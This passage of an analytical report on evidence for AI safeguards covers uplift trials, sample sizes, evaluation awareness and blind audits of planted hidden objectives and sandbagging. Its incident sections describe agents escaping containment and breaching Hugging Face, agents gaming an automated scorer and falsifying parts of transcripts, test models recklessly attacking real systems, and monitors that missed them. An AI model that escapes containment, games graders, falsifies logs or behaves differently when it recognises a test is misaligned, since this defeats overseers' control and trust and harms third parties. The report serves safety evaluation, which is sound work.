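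The partial results look better for AI. In the AI group, 69% completed the cell culture task, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this *post hoc* analysis after the planned one had produced too few successes to be informative, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned result. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for these people and these models.

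The models included o3, which had matched expert virologists on a written troubleshooting test, but participants couldn't use that knowledge to complete the tasks. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot, argues that such trials should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than aim for statistical significance, because regulators and designers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description can show a developer which kinds of help to restrict, but it can't supply the success rates that a risk model needs. Developers also do need a yes-or-no answer when they decide whether to release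 a model.

### What the trial measures

Hong and colleagues report that their models "did not have safety classifiers enabled". The models may have kept some protection, since switching off classifiers doesn't undo refusal training. But the trial essentially compares people using an unprotected model with people using no model. The difference between the groups therefore measures the help that a safeguard could remove. The trial can't show how much of that help any real safeguard removes, because nobody in it used one.

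In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices using language models with safeguards in place were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Comparing a protected model with no model measures residual uplift, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards, since no group had the same models without them.

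Subtracting one study's result from the other's would not show the effect of safeguards. AI helped novices by a factor of about 1.4 without classifiers and 4.2 with safeguards, probably because it is much easier to assist with answering questions on a screen than with handling cells, not because safeguards make models more helpful. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly. It recommends that future studies measure information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and report results for each kind of user. A well-equipped expert team may gain less from AI in relative terms than a novice does, yet a small gain for that team could matter more.

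The age of the models also limits the trial. It began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and included GPT-5 only in the last two weeks. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and a developer that cites it to support a current release is relying on results from models more than a year old.

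### A trial with three groups

A trial could measure both how much a model helps people and how much of that help a safeguard removes by randomly assigning participants to use no model, an unprotected model, or the same model with its safeguards on. If the success rates were 4%, 10% and 5% respectively, the safeguard would have lowered the success rate by 5 percentage points (10 − 5), and the protected model would still add 1 point compared with no model (5 − 4). Multiplying these differences by the number of attempts and the damage per success gives the mitigation effect and the residual uplift, respectively.

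The obstacle is the number of people. To compare success rates p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.0475 = 0.1375 and the squared difference is 0.0025, so n is about 7.85 × 55, or 432.

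| Difference in success rates | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 79 |
| 10% and 2% | 135 |
| 10% and 5% | 432 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |
| 5% and 4% | about 6,700 |

Three groups of 432 would require about 1,300 people. If each person followed the 2025 schedule of 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, the trial would take about 200,000 participant hours, more than eight times as many as the existing trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm limit of 0.5% for novel claims, which would increase each group from 432 to about 730 people.

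The last row of the table matters most for a decision to deploy. A trial with 432 people per group would probably detect that the safeguard works, but its estimate of the residual uplift would be 1 point, give or take 2.8, so the developer could not rule out that access to the protected model nearly doubles people's success rate. Reporting "no significant difference from the internet group" as evidence that the safeguard had removed the risk would be a mistake, because a small enough trial will almost always produce that result.

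Researchers can learn more from each participant by recording how far they progress and how long they take, not only whether they finish. The time taken is also an input to the uplift model of Clymer and colleagues. Easier tasks help too, because detecting a fall in the completion rate from 40% to 20% takes fewer than a fifth as many participants as detecting a fall from 10% to 5%.

Safeguards are also hard to test because ethical trials use harmless tasks, which a well-designed classifier lets through, so the protected and unprotected groups might receive the same answers. Researchers could adjust the classifier to block the practice tasks, but they would then be testing a slightly different classifier. They would also have to motivate participants to try to get round it, as an attacker would. If one participant found a way and told the others, the whole protected group could end up with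 an unprotected model. Assigning separate teams instead of individuals would limit that, but would require more people.

### The nearest things to a trial of a safeguard

Researchers have rarely assigned the safeguard itself at random. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) came close in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model instructed to argue either for or against it.

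| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard safeguards | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The points are on a 100-point scale of belief. OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference to this use. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. The instruction to be accurate cut the effect by more than half and left the model about as good at correcting false beliefs, so the study measured a side effect as well as a benefit. But the study randomised only which side the model took. Participants for each version were recruited separately, so some of the difference between rows could come from differences between those people.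 Whoever writes the model's instructions could also leave out the accuracy rule.

In a fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different models. Belief in the theory rose by 16 to 23 points after conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4, but fell by 14 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly refused or argued the other side. Random assignment shows that the choice of model caused this difference, but not which of the many ways GPT-5.2 differs from the others was responsible. A propagandist could use one of the other three models.

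Governance measures are sometimes easier to randomise. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. They were randomly assigned to see a label saying that an AI had written it, a label saying that a human expert had, or no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, yet the labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share the message. Testing only whether people noticed and believed the labels would have made the measure look successful.

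### Comparing a model with itself

To study a model's own behaviour, researchers can copy the model, train one copy to be safer and give both copies the same tests. The copies start out identical, so random assignment is unnecessary. It is harder to show that better test results mean better behaviour outside the tests.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 propose training methods to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents applied these methods to small open-weight models for about 30 minutes at a time. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one, so an improvement from 60% to 80% counts as half. The researchers combined three to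 five tests for each behaviour using a geometric mean, which drops to zero if a method fails to improve the result on even one test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

Picking the highest-scoring of many methods tends to overstate how well it works. The agents produced roughly 150 scored methods for each behaviour. If none of the 150 worked and each score contained random error with a standard deviation of three points, the best would still look about eight points better than the untrained model. The researchers therefore kept one test for each behaviour hidden from the agents. On that test, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten behaviours.

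They then used the hidden test to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer fully independent. They checked the chosen methods with simulated conversations that they had not used in the selection. The trained models did better in almost every comparison, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are much stronger evidence than a rise in the scores that the agents were trying to improve.

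In a follow-up, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result deserves less weight because the agent was optimising for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the score.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could also look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, mainly where success is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing behaviours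 with existing tests, so their result doesn't extend to failures that nobody yet knows how to test for. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

### When the model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make safety training look more effective than it is. For example, a model might learn nothing from the training except how to recognise tests.

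| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model recognises | 25% | 75% |
| Deception in recognised tests | 4% | 4% |
| Deception in unrecognised tests | 20% | 20% |
| Deception across all tests | 16% | 8% |

The measured rate of deception halves, but the model still deceives 20% of the time with real users, whose requests it doesn't take for tests. Evaluation awareness is a *confounder* here, a second factor that changes along with the training and could explain the drop.

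Britain's AI Security Institute measures whether a model recognises that it is being tested in two ways, according to *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). One is to count how often the model mentions being tested, in its answers or its written reasoning. The other is to show the model records of tests and of real use and ask it to tell them apart. Neither method is sufficient alone, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and one that can tell tests from real use when asked may not do so unprompted, or may behave the same either way.

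Evaluators can report results separately for tests that the model did and didn't mention recognising, which would expose the pattern in the table. This comparison is also imperfect, because the tests a model recognises may differ in other ways, such as being more far-fetched. A more direct check is to alter the model's recognition of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues in which altering a model's internal activity reduced its test-specific behaviour and moved its answers closer to those it gives in real use. If a trained model still behaves well after such a change, recognition is less likely to explain the improvement.

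The problem already affects real assessments. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. In their follow-up, Chen and colleagues rejected any training method that increased evaluation awareness. This removes the most obvious form of the error, as long as their measure detects awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

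### Blind auditing exercises

Some safety mechanisms are meant to find hidden flaws in a model before its release. They are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows which flaws those models have. In a *blind auditing exercise*, one team trains a flaw into a model and another team, which doesn't know what the flaw is, tries to discover it.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an exercise in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and not to reveal this objective. Several auditing teams identified the objective, but they relied heavily on samples of the model's training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The access given to outside auditors could therefore matter as much as their skill.

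Blinding the auditors makes these exercises convincing but hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't take part again. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team audited ten models for deliberate underperformance on tests, and acknowledges that this is too small a sample to estimate a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising only when the researchers tried them afterwards, knowing which models were underperforming. The paper doesn't treat this as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked blind.

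With automated auditors, researchers can repeat an audit as often as they like. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and an AI agent to investigate them. The agent's success varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Behaviours learned from artificial documents were easier to find than those learned from demonstrations, and additional training not to confess made detection harder still.

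A detection rate measured on planted flaws may not apply to flaws that arise by accident in ordinary training. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a serious hidden flaw, and its auditors find nothing. If the auditors would catch 80% of such flaws and never raise false alarms, the chance falls to about 2%. If they would catch only 30%, because the real flaw is harder to find than the planted ones, it falls only to about 7%, though the audit report would look the same.

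## Incidents and the record of deployed systems

Safeguards are switched on when they are tested. In daily operation, staff may have turned a safeguard off, left it out of one product or ignored its alerts, and red-team scores don't measure any of that. Anthropic's classifiers have some of the best red-team results of any safeguard. But from May 2025 to April 2026, the company didn't run its biological-weapons classifiers on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access, and they had been vetted by outside vendors rather than Anthropic. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so no review system could detect the gap.

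Anthropic later had a model search every message those people had sent. After Anthropic excluded its own teams' work and red-team exercises, 62 high-risk transcripts remained. Staff read all of them and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but an important safeguard was missing from about 133 million exchanges over eleven months. Anthropic also raised the risk rating it had published in February from "very low" to "low" because that assessment had overlooked these platforms.

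### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could attack software. It had switched off its cyber misuse filters to see the models' full ability and relied on containment instead. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a task with software tools, was supposed to run in isolation without direct internet access, but it could fetch software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

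Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to cheat with, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not stop such agents.

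The containment had already failed several times. On 26 May agents reached the internet through the same service, and an internal team noticed disallowed access around that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the cyber test. On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run, and nobody did, so the tool worked but didn't reduce risk. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents reached the internet again the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these incidents as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

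Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI investigated a separate alert on 19 July, connected the two events on 20 July and announced its models' role on 21 July.

OpenAI has since restricted network access across its research systems, put a second, independent layer of isolation around risky work, and extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and evaluation. Staff who respond to a severe alert are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This change most directly addresses the decision that staff made in June.

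The incident also exposed a side effect of other companies' safeguards. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that AI providers' guardrails refused requests from Hugging Face's incident responders because they could not distinguish the responders from attackers. A red-team test would have counted those refusals as successes, but they led the responders to switch to an open-weight model on their own hardware to reconstruct what had happened.

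### Misconfigured tests at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left a connection open. The models therefore had no barrier to overcome, and Anthropic had left its usual classifiers off for the test. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins.

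In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that it had missed in its first search. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models appeared to believe that everything they reached was simulated. After closer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. An evaluator who relied on the first account would have looked only at the test environment.

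Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The company now runs a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment and alerts a person. It also asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to state in the prompt which systems the model may access.

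Meta's case became public through the press. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited unnamed sources who said that Muse Spark 1.1 had breached another company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular that had given the model internet access, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Ticong (2026) reports in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* that Meta told the BBC it would publish more once it had established the facts.

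Google confirmed its incident after the other three companies had disclosed theirs. Willison (2026) writes that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* acknowledges that internet access was unintentionally available in a few of its tests. Irregular says it has fixed the problems and added safeguards, and that its audit continues.

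After the first two disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two cases in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. Four developers have now reported such cases, but the cases aren't all independent evidence. Anthropic, Meta and Google used the same tester, Irregular. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also counts OpenAI among Irregular's affected clients, although the Hugging Face attack began in OpenAI's own systems. Treating the cases as independent can therefore make one supplier's mistakes look like an industry-wide failure rate.

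### What a case report can support

One well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a mechanism is in force. Anthropic said that its test models had no internet access, but in six runs they did. These cases don't refute claims about the filters on public products, because the developers had deliberately switched those filters off.

A case report can't supply a rate. The behaviour occurred in six of 141,006 runs, about 4 in 100,000, but that total includes every run in which Anthropic thought a connection was possible, whether or not the model faced a real target. The low figure mostly reflects how seldom the circumstances arose. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Someone assessing the models' training needs the simulation rates,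 though Anthropic isn't sure how well its simulation predicts behaviour in the real world.

A case report also cannot show what a working mechanism prevented, because successful containment produces no incident. Developers have tried to fill this gap by running their current safeguards on the old transcripts. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also reran the test with the instructions and software its products use, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

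Anthropic reports that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that a safeguard in its coding product would have blocked two of them. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

These replays are the nearest thing to evidence of whether the safeguard would have caught the incidents, but they favour the safeguard because the developer already knows what it should catch. Replaying a few bad transcripts also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise in millions of ordinary runs, or whether tired staff would act on a real alarm. Anthropic's results are somewhat more credible because they include a case the safeguard missed. METR did not check OpenAI's claims about its monitoring, which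 were outside the scope of METR's investigation.

The transcripts may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Both statements could be true if they refer to different records, but an investigator would want network logs that the agents could not edit. US Representative Casar's office pressed Anthropic for evidence other than transcripts.

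### How much a quiet period shows

Most systems have no known serious incidents, and developers can reasonably ask what credit they deserve for that. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same chance p of an incident. The chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

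The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no incidents would occur less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 days without an incident, the upper bound is 0.3% a day, or about one incident a year. A developer would need 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show in this way that one happens less than once in 1,000 years.

The rule assumes that someone notices every incident. If people notice only a share d of them, the bound rises to 3/(n × d).

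| Days without a known incident | Upper bound per year if people notice all incidents | If they notice half | If they notice one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 22 | 110 |
| 365 | 3 | 6 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 11 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Before its July review, Anthropic knew of no break-ins in those 141,006 test runs because nobody had searched the record for them. The rule would have given an upper bound of about 2 per 100,000 runs, half the rate that the review then found.

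The trials must also be independent, but these runs were not. Four of the six attacks came from the same test with the same target. If a fault lies in a test environment's setup, thousands of runs in that environment amount to little more than one trial. If the 141,006 runs had used 50 environments, the bound on the share of faulty environments would have been 3/50, or 6%, however many times each environment was run.

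The count of days without an incident should arguably restart whenever the system changes. A developer that replaces its model every four months never gets more than about 120 such days on any one model, which can't bring the upper bound on the incident rate below about nine a year. Experience with the previous model is still useful evidence if the new one is similar. But OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be more persistent and to work better with other agents, which made experience with earlier models a poor guide to its behavior.

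Attackers also change. A safeguard against misuse is tested only when someone seriously tries to get past it, so a year without such attempts doesn't test it. In the case of Anthropic's contractors, the review found no confirmed misuse among about 50,000 people. If the review would have caught every case, the upper bound on the misuse rate is 6 people per 100,000, so another group of the same size could be expected to include as many as three people who misuse their access. That bound offers little reassurance where a single person could cause a catastrophe. A period without incidents can still be evidence, and METR has used one in an external review. Such evidence is strongest when many capable people had both the opportunity and a reason to cause an incident, and someone was looking for one.

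### Misuse reports, bans and bounties

Developers also publish figures on the misuse they catch. The number of cases detected is the number that occurred multiplied by the share detected, plus any false alarms. Suppose a developer caught 200 of 1,000 cases last year and catches 400 this year, with no false alarms. The rise has several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Cases that occurred | Share detected | Cases missed |
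|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse doubled | 2,000 | 20% | 1,600 |
| Detection doubled | 1,000 | 40% | 600 |
| Misuse halved and detection quadrupled | 500 | 80% | 100 |

The published count is the same in the first and last rows, even though twice as many cases go undetected as before in the first row and the safeguard has improved greatly in the last.

Real figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic lists 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material for January to June 2026, and 5,005 pieces of reported content for the preceding six months. These figures don't establish a threefold rise, because the first counts reports and the second counts pieces of content. About 84% of the 2026 reports came from matching files against a list of known material, so the total depends on the length of that list as well as on what people upload. Another 2,018 came from a classifier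 that looks for new material, and the count doesn't show how much the classifier missed.

Ban statistics have similar limits. In the second half of 2025, banned users filed about 52,000 appeals with Anthropic, which reversed about 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of those appealed. That rate doesn't measure the share of bans that were mistaken, because many wrongly banned people may never appeal and the company decides the appeals itself. The number of bans also doesn't show how many people opened new accounts or moved to another provider.

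In a September threat report, Anthropic (2026) tries to assess harm more directly by judging how much AI increased the speed, scale and depth of an attacker's activity in individual cases between December 2025 and August 2026. This is the right question, but the answer depends on analysts' estimates of what the attacker would have achieved without AI, and the company can describe only attackers it caught. If the most skilled attackers avoid detection, the published cases will understate what AI adds for them.

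The number of weaknesses reported through a bounty programme depends partly on how long people search. Suppose 1,000 hours of searching produce 20 valid reports one year and 3,000 hours produce 30 the next. The number of reports has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per 1,000 hours, which suggests that weaknesses have become harder to find. If the developer published only the number of reports, its safeguard would appear to have become weaker.

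A developer can tell an increase in misuse from an improvement in detection by running last year's detector on this year's traffic, because a change in that detector's count can't come from better detection. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations would reveal some of the misuse that all the detectors miss, although finding rare misuse takes very large samples. If a sample of 10,000 conversations contains no misuse, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.03% on the misuse rate, which is up to 30,000 conversations in every 100 million.

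Two detection methods that work independently can be used to estimate the total number of cases, including those neither method found. If one finds n₁ cases, the other finds n₂, and m cases are found by both, the total is roughly n₁ × n₂ / m. Suppose a classifier finds 200 cases, outside tips reveal 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The classifier caught 20 of the 100 cases revealed by tips, so it probably catches about a fifth of all cases, and the total is about 1,000. The estimate is too low if both methods mostly find careless people.

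### Data that would make the record informative

Most incident reports omit the denominator, the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. METR reports that OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 joined the message board, but the chance of joining depended on the task. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. A useful denominator would count agents given those unsolved tasks separately. AISI's count of 10 out-of-scope runs in 122 is more informative than most incident reports because it includes a denominator and the test conditions.

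Public databases can't yet supply such rates. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI incidents, has two entries for the Meta case. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property, while *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) reports no actual damage. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated September, although the incidents it covers took place between April and July. Anyone who counts entries by month would count the Meta incident twice and put the Anthropic incidents in the wrong month.

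Near misses, failures that stop short of harm, would provide much more data than harmful incidents because they happen more often. OpenAI's list of events from May to early July is in effect a near-miss record, but the company assembled most of it afterwards. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication at the time. A developer that logged every attempt to leave a test environment could see whether attempts were becoming more frequent and what share got past each layer of protection. It could then estimate the breach rate before the first breach. For example, if 10 attempts a month get past the first layer and the second stops 98% of them, a breach should occur about once every five months.

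The time between a failure and its discovery matters too, because harm can continue throughout it.

| Failure | Began | Developer recognised or ended it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological filters off for Anthropic's contractors | May 2025 | April 2026 | 11 months |
| Anthropic's fourth test incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | July 2026 | About 3 months |
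| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |

Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply indicated that its own systems would have caught the test incidents. The criticism is fair for the period before July, when the company generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the fact. Containment can be much faster than discovery. When an outside tip revealed that some contractors had obtained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models, the company shut it off within 90 minutes, but the contractors had already had access for several weeks. A developer that publishes only its response time leaves out the time before discovery, which can be most of the exposure.

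According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned repairs address the cause. Reports should also state how many transcripts the developer searched, by what method, and with what chance of catching a known failure. Anthropic found its incidents by searching, and until developers publish these details, ranking them by number of incidents would favor companies that search less.

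## Evidence on company commitments, audits and laws

A company policy or a law can reduce harm only by changing what people in a company do. Testing a governance measure therefore requires evidence on whether it covers the dangerous activity, whether it changes how companies behave, and whether the new behaviour prevents harm.

Suppose ten new models a year would each cause 10 units of harm, and a law requires developers to commission an outside test before release. The law covers eight of the models. Developers obey it for six, but they would have commissioned tests for four of those anyway, so the law adds two tests. If a test and the resulting repairs cut a model's harm by 30%, the law prevents 2 × 10 × 0.3, or 6 units out of 100. A study of compliance would correctly report that developers obeyed the law in 75% of cases, but that figure doesn't measure how much harm the law prevented.

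Much of the published research grades only the wording of company policies. Some studies check whether companies did what they promised. Very few try to estimate what companies would have done without the promise or the law, which is needed to measure its effect.

### Grading the text

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from December 2025, is the most detailed assessment of these frameworks. In it, researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

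Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for commitments to look for kinds of risk they hadn't already listed. None reached 25% for stating, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%, because companies mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

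A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%. SaferAI takes this as a sign that much stronger frameworks are feasible, but 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers. SaferAI acknowledges that companies with less capable models may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. It also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

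These scores measure whether a company has made a commitment, so a company that sets its danger threshold far too high still gets credit for having one. Rankings also depend on what the graders count. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20% in this assessment, but AI Lab Watch, a website whose scores cover more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%.

An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), comes closer to assessing risk. It sets out seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. One criterion, credibility, is how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. Graders look for a causal pathway from the framework's components to acceptable risk, empirical evidence for that pathway, and agreement among experts, which counts as weaker support than empirical evidence.

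The rubric lists the right things to look for, but it can't supply the evidence. The paper proposing it acknowledges that many criteria are hard to measure objectively, that only a limited number of people could grade credibly, and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. The rubric also gives every criterion the same weight, though the paper acknowledges that they are probably not equally important. A framework with excellent reporting rules and useless safeguards could therefore get mostly good grades.

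In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company safety frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards, or described a process for estimating that risk. They wrote the paper for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, but they speak only for themselves.

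Collman and colleagues object that companies guard against the dangers they have thought of and in effect treat all others as posing no risk. Anthropic, for example, wrote in its policy that it didn't yet understand the risks of highly persuasive models well enough to include them in its commitments. In the same policy, it promised a compelling case that it had left no substantial threat unevaluated. Collman and colleagues also object to wording that treats test results as facts about a model. A test can miss a capability, so its result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

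Collman and colleagues want companies to estimate total risk, even if the estimate is a guess, so that others can challenge it. Such an estimate could be as rough as the epidemic forecasts, with their 200-fold range, but a company that published a range that wide would at least be admitting how little it knows, which it doesn't do by publishing a list of thresholds. They also suspect that companies avoid estimates because honest ones would scare off investors. This is less convincing, because the difficulty of making an estimate would explain the omission just as well.

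### When the text changes

A grade applies to one version of a document. SaferAI gave the highest score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks, one commitment at a time. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to a companion document or non-binding section. Zhu also found that someone who read only the company's own account of a revision would miss 64% of the changes, counting new commitments as changes. For about half of the missed changes, the account mentioned the general area but not what had changed, and for the rest it gave no hint. Readers would miss weakened commitments more often (70%) than strengthened ones (52%).

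Google DeepMind set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and originally gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It later replaced this with acceleration from "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" the capability levels.

Claude models did much of the coding in Zhu's study, although Anthropic, which makes them, is one of the companies studied. No second person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models largely agreed with the final codes on whether a commitment had weakened, but much less on whether the company had announced the change. The 75% figure, on weakening, is therefore more reliable than the 64% figure, on announcements.

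Revisions can also hide a broken commitment. According to SaferAI's assessment, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber tests. In August it published a final framework without the thresholds, so anyone who checked Grok 4 against only that version would find no breach.

### Checking compliance

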